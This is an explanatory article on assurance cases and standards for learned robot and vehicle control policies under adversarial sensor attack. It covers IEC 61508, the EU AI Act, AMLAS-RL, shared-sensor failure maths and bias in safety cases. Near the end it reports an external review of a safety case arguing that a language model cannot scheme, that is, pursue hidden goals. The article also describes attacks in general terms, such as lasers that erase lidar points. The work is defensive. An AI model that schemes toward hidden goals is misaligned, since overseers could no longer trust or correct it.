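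Under the original Act, AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an independent conformity assessment. A walking policy with no safety role might fall outside Article 15. The original Act applied these rules to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028, so the duty had not begun for these products by December 2026 under either date. Lawmakers have also debated how to divide the regulation of AI in machinery between this Act and the Machinery Regulation, so makers need to check the amended text of both.

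The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Adler and Klaes criticized the old directive and its listed standards for not considering machine learning in safety functions, an omission that could keep useful autonomous machines off the market. The new regulation requires an independent assessment of safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. It does not make clear whether this requirement covers a policy that stops learning before sale.

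The regulation also requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This requirement applies where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, and is not limited to learned software. A maker who knows that a simple printed pattern makes its robot hit people would have difficulty arguing that such an attack was unforeseeable. The regulation separately requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption.

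UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system and show that they have assessed and reduced the risks to each vehicle type. Its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024. UN Regulation 157 sets performance requirements for automated lane keeping, and the UN has drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that relies on a safety case. None of these rules sets a pass mark for adversarial changes to a neural network's input.

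The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 15. Car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator's cybersecurity guidance is not binding. The workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards. ANSI/A3 R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218, is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it.

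### Is there a numerical limit for perturbations?

The table brings together the documents' scope, numerical targets and coverage.

| Document | Scope | Numerical target | Learned components | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Electronic safety systems in general | SIL 1 to 4 | No accepted route; AI entry under review | Recommends threat analysis if foreseeable |
| ISO 13849-1 (2023) | Safety functions of machine controls | Performance levels a to e | No specific method | Left mainly to other documents |
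| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety | None | Classes and guidance, no requirements | Guidance on adversarial inputs |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | AI and functional safety | To be used with other standards' targets | Planned requirements | General considerations |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots | Performance levels for safety functions | No specific method | Security that affects safety |
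| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in road vehicles | Random hardware failure rates | No specific method | Requires contact with security staff |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Unsafe vehicle behaviour without a fault | Maker sets acceptance criteria | Covers their performance limits | Excluded |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | No universal target | Main subject | Left mainly to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Maker justifies its own | Covered by the safety case | Safety case must consider security |
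| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Road-vehicle cybersecurity | Feasibility and risk ratings | No specific method | Main subject |
| IEC 62443 series | Industrial cybersecurity | Security levels 1 to 4 | No specific method | Main subject |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI | None | Main subject | Includes adversarial inputs |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | None for attacks | Independent assessment of some safety functions | Foreseeable malicious attempts |
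| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | None | No specific method | Main subject |

None of these documents specifies the perturbation size (ε) a policy must withstand, the minimum share of attacks it must withstand, or the number of adversaries to train. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes formal methods for assessing a neural network's robustness, but users have to choose the range of inputs and the property to prove.

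A standard could require each maker to set its own limits for sensor error, based on measurements of its sensors. A single limit would not suit all robots, because a 3° tilt error can topple one robot and barely affect another with wider feet, and a limit on pixel brightness can't be applied to tilt. Standards for electromagnetic interference already specify the field strength that equipment must withstand in a given environment. A similar approach could work for sensor errors that testers can reproduce, although nobody could list every pattern an attacker might print.

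Until such a standard exists, the maker chooses the limit. A buyer cannot tell from "complies with IEC 61508" or "meets performance level d" whether anyone tested the policy by attacking it. The buyer also needs to know the threat model used in the tests.

### Do the standards suit learned controllers?

Adler and Klaes argue that adding AI techniques to the existing SIL tables would not work because the standards do not state how much each software technique reduces the chance of failure. Without those figures, no one can show that a new AI technique is equally effective. They also compare SIL 4, which allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, with common image classifiers, which get between one in 10 and one in 1,000 answers wrong.

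The argument about effectiveness is stronger than the comparison of error rates, because one wrong answer from a classifier does not necessarily make a safety function fail. The robot may take many pictures before it has to act. Adler and Klaes propose replacing fixed tables with an assurance case, in which the maker argues that its chosen measures are enough for a particular use.

Much of the expert work on certification also leaves out this problem. For *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues brought together specialists from aviation, rail and car companies. They limited the study to supervised learning in which training ends before use, and excluded reinforcement learning and cybersecurity. They considered this a reasonable first step, but an attack on a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning involves both excluded subjects.

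The standards writers accept part of the criticism. The proposal for TS 22440 acknowledges that existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI harder for industries to adopt. The writers are keeping the established process of hazard analysis and risk reduction and adding methods for learned components. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI.

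TR 5469 and the TS 22440 drafts also offer a way to use AI without trusting it fully, in which conventional safety functions protect people from the equipment the AI controls. This works well for a wheeled robot that can simply stop when a certified scanner detects someone, but less well for a humanoid that needs its learned policy to stop without falling.

Safety standards have come to cover a distrusted technology before. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted they were fit for safety systems because software was harder to understand than wired relays, its faults could stay hidden, and changes could introduce new ones. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and certified programmable controllers are now common.

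The comparison supports continued work on standards, but learned policies present a harder problem. Engineers could make conventional software safer by restricting the programming language, dividing the program into small modules and tracing each requirement to the code. They cannot trace "stay upright with a 3° tilt error" to particular weights in a neural network. According to TR 5469, training data added to reduce one risk can also weaken protection against another, so engineers cannot verify each measure separately.

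## An assurance case for a defended policy, worked through

No standard specifies how well a policy must withstand attacks, so a maker has to argue that its own tests and protections are enough. An assurance case sets out that argument, and engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform (Hawkins, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) limits each safety case to a specific application and operating environment.

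### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the emergency stop halts the robot in time". Evidence is a record of what someone observed, such as the results of 3,000 stop tests. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. A broad claim usually rests on several narrower ones, so the case forms a tree, with evidence at the ends of the branches.

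Suppose the claim about the emergency stop rests on three others: the scanner detects people, the computer sends the command, and the brakes hold. The stop can still fail when all three are true, for instance if an intruder blocks the command on its way to the brakes. The argument needs a fourth claim, that the stop has no other way to fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls this a side condition and asks for evidence for it too. A team that thinks only about faults can easily overlook deliberate attacks when assessing this claim.

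Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to write down the case's assumptions and keep checking them while the system is in use. If a car's pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an assurance case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a video of the stop failing. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the 3,000 tests may have used an older version of the brakes.

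### A delivery vehicle in six stages

AMLAS is mainly about supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, University of York, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper's example is a simulated two-wheel-drive vehicle that must carry goods to a destination while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones, which could damage the goods. The vehicle has 48 range readings, 16 each for the destination, the zones and the obstacle, and enough energy for 250 time steps.

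In the first stage, scoping, the team works out what the learned component must do to keep the whole system safe. Here that produced three requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it hits the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

The second stage translates these into requirements for the policy, which stay the same because the policy has full control of this vehicle. The third stage, data management, differs most from the original AMLAS. AMLAS-RL replaces the datasets used in supervised learning with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

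In the fourth stage, the developers wrote the reward and trained the policy. The vehicle earned reward for getting closer to its destination, and lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. In the fifth stage, the verification team ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour, which a program checked against the requirements.

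| Result | Required | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed SR1 and SR2 when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the third stage. They describe the sixth stage, deployment, but do not carry it out. The team would test the policy as part of the complete delivery system, log the sequence of events before each failure, and possibly add a safety filter.

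The tests near the obstacle show what a separate team can find when random starts have shown no problem. But neither success rate is precise enough to show whether the policy meets SR1. With 60.8% success in 500 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 65%, and with 57.6% in 250 trials, it could be as high as 64%. The evidence for SR2 is also weak, because SR2 limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission and the evidence is an average. If half the missions spent 5 steps there and half spent 26, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would break the rule.

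A reviewer should also query two details. A collision rate of 7.56% is impossible with exactly 1,000 trials. The printed formulas for the probability model also swap the codes for arriving and colliding, so read literally, they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The swap is probably a misprint, because the reported results make sense.

The six stages do not cover deliberate attack. None of the trials altered a sensor reading, and Imrie and colleagues state that the simulator can capture the vehicle and its surroundings "perfectly". The original AMLAS guidance mentions adversarial behaviour once, as one possible source of wrong inputs, but only in the deployment stage, after the team has trained and verified the policy.

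The method does let a team address attacks at an earlier stage. Hawkins and colleagues require every case to include robustness requirements, and they accept a security requirement as a safety requirement if it affects how dangerous the policy's output could be. In the second stage, a team could therefore add a requirement about altered readings and carry it through all the later stages.

### Adding a claim about altered observations

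Suppose the maker wants to use the vehicle in a warehouse where people walk. SR3 is far too weak for this, because at ten missions an hour it would allow a collision every hour. The maker sets a target of one dangerous failure per million hours for accidental causes and adds a fourth requirement, SR4, that the vehicle must not injure anyone if the range readings are wrong for any reason. For attacks, the maker assumes that someone will attempt one.

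SR4 rests on five narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would be enough | Evidence usually available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the hazards | An analysis of how wrong readings could hurt someone, by safety and security staff together | A safety analysis of noise and faults | Nobody has asked what an attacker could cause |
| The perturbation bound is realistic | Errors measured on site against an independent reference, and trials of attacks on each sensor | A data sheet, or a value of ε from earlier research | The bound has no link to this vehicle's sensors |
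| The policy withstands adaptive attacks within the bound | New adversaries trained against the finished system, then trials on the real vehicle | Standard attacks in simulation | A stronger attack may exist, and the simulator may be wrong |
| An independent protection limits harm beyond the bound | Stop tests with the policy's sensors corrupted, and a check for shared parts | A failure rate for the stop alone | The policy and the stop may fail together |
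| The maker monitors changes and incidents | A separate record of true distances, and rules for when to retest or halt the fleet | Logs of what the policy observed | The log cannot show that a reading was false |

For the first claim, *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) offers a systematic way to look for hazards. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control and not only of parts. Analysts divide a mission into phases, then ask whether each control action could cause harm if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed, too weak or too long.

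Senczyszyn and colleagues tested a simulated delivery drone that had to fly around a tree, with 20 runs at each wind speed. It succeeded in every run in still air, 95% of runs at 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Even in still air, it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre limit allowed, though this did not count as a failure. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 metres a second.

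Turning test results into an operating limit is a good idea, but this limit has little support. One failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The proposed tests cover sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delays and weather, but not deliberate attacks. For the warehouse vehicle, the analysts would also have to ask who could deliberately cause a wrong reading.

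They would also have to look beyond the simulator. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often handle sensor noise badly, including reflections that confuse lidar. The real vehicle's sensors may also leave gaps. If each of its 16 obstacle sensors measured along one narrow beam, neighbouring beams would be almost 0.8 metres apart 2 metres away, and a person could stand between them.

For the second claim, suppose the team compares the range readings with a surveyed map of the warehouse and finds errors of up to 5 centimetres. The attack analysis then shows that a laser can make an object vanish from the readings, as Sato and colleagues did with a car's lidar, which could cause an error of several metres. Widening the bound to cover that error would be pointless, because no policy can steer around a person who does not appear in its observations. The team can set the bound at 5 centimetres,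 or slightly more for safety, and rely on the independent protection for people hidden by the attack.

A bound in centimetres also makes the claim easier to judge. According to Hawkins and colleagues, a proof that a network tolerates changes up to ε is useful only if engineers can translate ε into something meaningful in the real world. An engineer who knows only that a network tolerates a change of 0.06 in each pixel of one image can predict little about how it will perform in rain.

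The third claim needs the adaptive tests that any defended policy should pass, with an adversary that tries to cause collisions. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 attacked missions without a collision would support an upper limit of 1% on the probability of a collision per attacked mission. That limit falls far short of SR4 and applies only to the adversaries the team trained, so most of the remaining protection has to come from the stop.

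### When the policy and the stop share a sensor

Suppose the policy issues an unsafe command once per thousand hours, and an independent emergency stop fails once per thousand demands. The two fail together at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\text{one per million hours}$$

Multiplying is correct only if the stop is no more likely to fail when the policy does. Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands come from a sensor error that also disables the stop. For the other 99%, the stop still fails once per thousand demands. If β is the shared fraction, *u* the rate of unsafe commands and *q* the stop's probability of failure, the rate is

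$$\lambda=u\left[(1-\beta)\,q+\beta\right]=10^{-3}\left[0.99\times10^{-3}+0.01\right]\approx1.1\times10^{-5}\text{ per hour}$$

This is about 11 dangerous failures per million hours, and ten of them come from the shared sensor.

| Unsafe commands that also disable the stop | Dangerous failures per million hours | The same with a stop ten times more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
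| 1% | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 100.9 | 100.1 |

A better stop helps a great deal if it is independent but very little if 1% of the causes are shared, so the maker would do better to spend the money on a separate sensor.

To show by observation that the shared fraction is no more than 0.1%, the maker would need about 3,000 unsafe commands without a shared failure. At one unsafe command per thousand hours, that would take three million hours. The maker therefore has to rely mainly on the design, by giving the stop a sensor that works on a different physical principle, with its own wiring, power supply and computer. On the delivery vehicle, this could be a pressure-sensitive bumper wired straight to the brakes.

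Testing the stop on its own is much quicker. At one test a minute, 3,000 tests take 50 hours, and if none fails, they support the figure of one failure per thousand demands. But if every test uses accurate range readings, the results don't show whether the stop works when a false reading causes the demand. Some tests should corrupt the policy's sensors and then check whether the stop still works.

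An attacker who corrupts the shared sensor can both cause the unsafe command and disable the stop, so the stop may give no protection. If such an attack happened to a vehicle once per 100,000 hours, it would add ten dangerous failures per million hours. With a separate stop that the attacker could not reach, the same attacks would add only 0.01. The benefit disappears if the attacker can reach both sensors, so the security team has to examine the stop as carefully as the policy.

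### How changes affect the evidence

The last of the five claims matters most after the sale. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to monitor the policy's outputs and the assumptions behind the case, and to prepare a response for when something goes wrong. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) developed a running estimate of the probability that an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway was within 2 metres of the centre line. The estimate accounts for whether the camera image looks unlike those used in training. They tested it in a flight simulator.

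A warehouse vehicle could use a similar estimate to slow down when its confidence drops. But the estimate would still depend on the vehicle's sensors, and Franzmeyer and colleagues showed that an attacker can make false observations look normal. Ceiling cameras with a separate data link would give investigators a second record of where the vehicle and the people were.

Asaadi and colleagues also warn that a change to a system or its learned components can invalidate a case that was accepted earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why with a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim. If *a* is the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and *b* is the chance of seeing it when the claim is false, the measure is

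$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

Suppose a policy gets through 300 missions under attack without a collision. If that outcome has a 90% chance when the policy is robust and 5% when it isn't, the measure is 0.89, which is strong support for robustness.

The maker then retrains the policy to handle a new floor. To judge whether the old test result still counts as evidence, the maker compares how likely that result would have been if the new policy is robust and if it is not. If retraining might have changed anything, the two probabilities could be nearly equal, and the measure falls close to zero. If the maker can show that retraining barely altered the policy's behaviour, the probabilities might be 90% and 60%, which gives 0.2. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting exact numbers on such judgements, but making the comparison can reveal that an impressive test report is about a different system.

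Retraining is likely to matter, because when Shi and colleagues hardened a policy against pushes in one direction, a second adversary soon exposed a remaining weakness in the other. AMLAS requires teams to repeat its deployment stage for every update, but a retrained defended policy must also be tested against new adversaries, as in the verification stage. The sensor error measurements and the tests of the stop's hardware may still be valid, though demands on the stop may be more frequent than before.

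A new sensor has its own errors, so the team has to measure the bound again. If the bound grows, the earlier attack tests no longer cover it. Replacing lidar with stereo cameras, for example, would remove the danger from lasers that erase lidar points but introduce a danger from repeating patterns. If the stop also uses the new sensor, the shared fraction changes too.

Even if the vehicle and its software are identical, a new site presents different situations. Glass doors in a warehouse may cause larger range errors, and a shop open to the public lets strangers place objects in the vehicle's path. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) makes the related point that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it assumes that future data will resemble past data.

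### Operating safely while the evidence is incomplete

A maker rarely has all this evidence before the first delivery. Hawkins suggests temporarily restricting a system, or even halting it, when its assurance case is challenged or the system changes, until the team has assessed the effect. Such restrictions can also make a first deployment acceptable.

The first vehicles could work behind a locked fence. Ten of them running around the clock would log 30,000 hours in about four months. If they issued one unsafe command per thousand hours, that would yield about 30 unsafe commands, enough to estimate the rate to within about 40% without putting anyone at risk. The maker could also hire people to attack the vehicles during these months, since ordinary running would reveal little about attacks.

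A new policy can also start as a shadow, receiving live sensor data while an established controller drives. Hawkins and colleagues list this among the ways to test a learned component in its real surroundings. For a control policy, the test cannot show whether small errors would build up over time, because the shadow's actions never move the vehicle.

Lower speed reduces the harm if all other safeguards fail. Suppose a loaded vehicle weighs 100 kilograms, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second.

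| Speed | Stopping distance | Energy on impact without braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.86 m | 113 joules |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.16 m | 12.5 joules |

At the lower speed, a soft bumper about 20 centimetres deep could stop the vehicle before its rigid frame reached a person. The speed limit has to be in the motor hardware or another part that does not use the policy's observations. A limit that slows the vehicle only when its sensors detect someone would fail under the same attack as the policy.

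Keeping people away for part of the day is less reliable than a fence. If people are in the aisles 5% of the time and accidental failures are equally likely at any hour, only one accidental failure in 20 will happen while they are there, but an attacker can wait until they are present to cause one.

### Arguing toward a wanted conclusion

The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that their writers start from the conclusion. A company that wants to sell a vehicle looks for evidence that it is safe and overlooks evidence that it is not. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have worked on safety cases for years, accept this risk as a credible objection.

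The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the main dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Hawkins cites another of the inquiry's findings, that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. The two readings are compatible, because a bad safety case can make people stop looking for a danger that a good one would have found.

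Nancy Leveson, who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, would rather have regulators require a fixed process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 message to a mailing list on system safety, she argued that a company following such a process cannot leave unfavourable evidence out of what it shows the regulator. This is a strong argument where engineers know what the process should contain, but they don't yet agree on one for defended policies. A fixed process can also omit a danger, and then every company that follows it will miss the same one. A company that followed the six stages of the AMLAS-RL example exactly would never test an attack.

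One response is to have outsiders review the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing reasons and unresolved defeaters. Two of them checked separate branches of the argument and then criticized each other's work. This was a single case about a language model, but a robot's safety case could have any of the same faults. Reviewers also need access to the trained policy, because they cannot tell from a document whether a better adversary would have made the vehicle crash.

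The other reply is to search for counter-evidence while writing the case. Hawkins, who helped write both AMLAS and AMLAS-RL, has developers look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, before outside reviewers see it. In his insulin pump example, this search reveals that the hazard list omitted allergic reactions to the pump's materials. The developers must then record each challenge and answer it with evidence, a design change, a monitor or a rule for operators.

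Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. For the delivery vehicle, its top claim would be "someone can make this vehicle injure a person", and the people writing it would train adversaries, shine lasers at the lidar and look for parts that the policy and the stop share. They would do this best if the maker paid them for each failure they found.

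These replies probably reduce the bias, but the evidence for them is thin. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, find that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and document them poorly, and propose a standard record for each one. Habli and colleagues note that any safety activity faces the question of whether it works and is worth its cost. Calculating overall confidence doesn't settle the matter either. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such technique would give practitioners trustworthy results. A buyer would learn more from a list of the attacks that succeeded, and what the maker changed after each one, than from a statement that the maker is "95% confident" in the vehicle.
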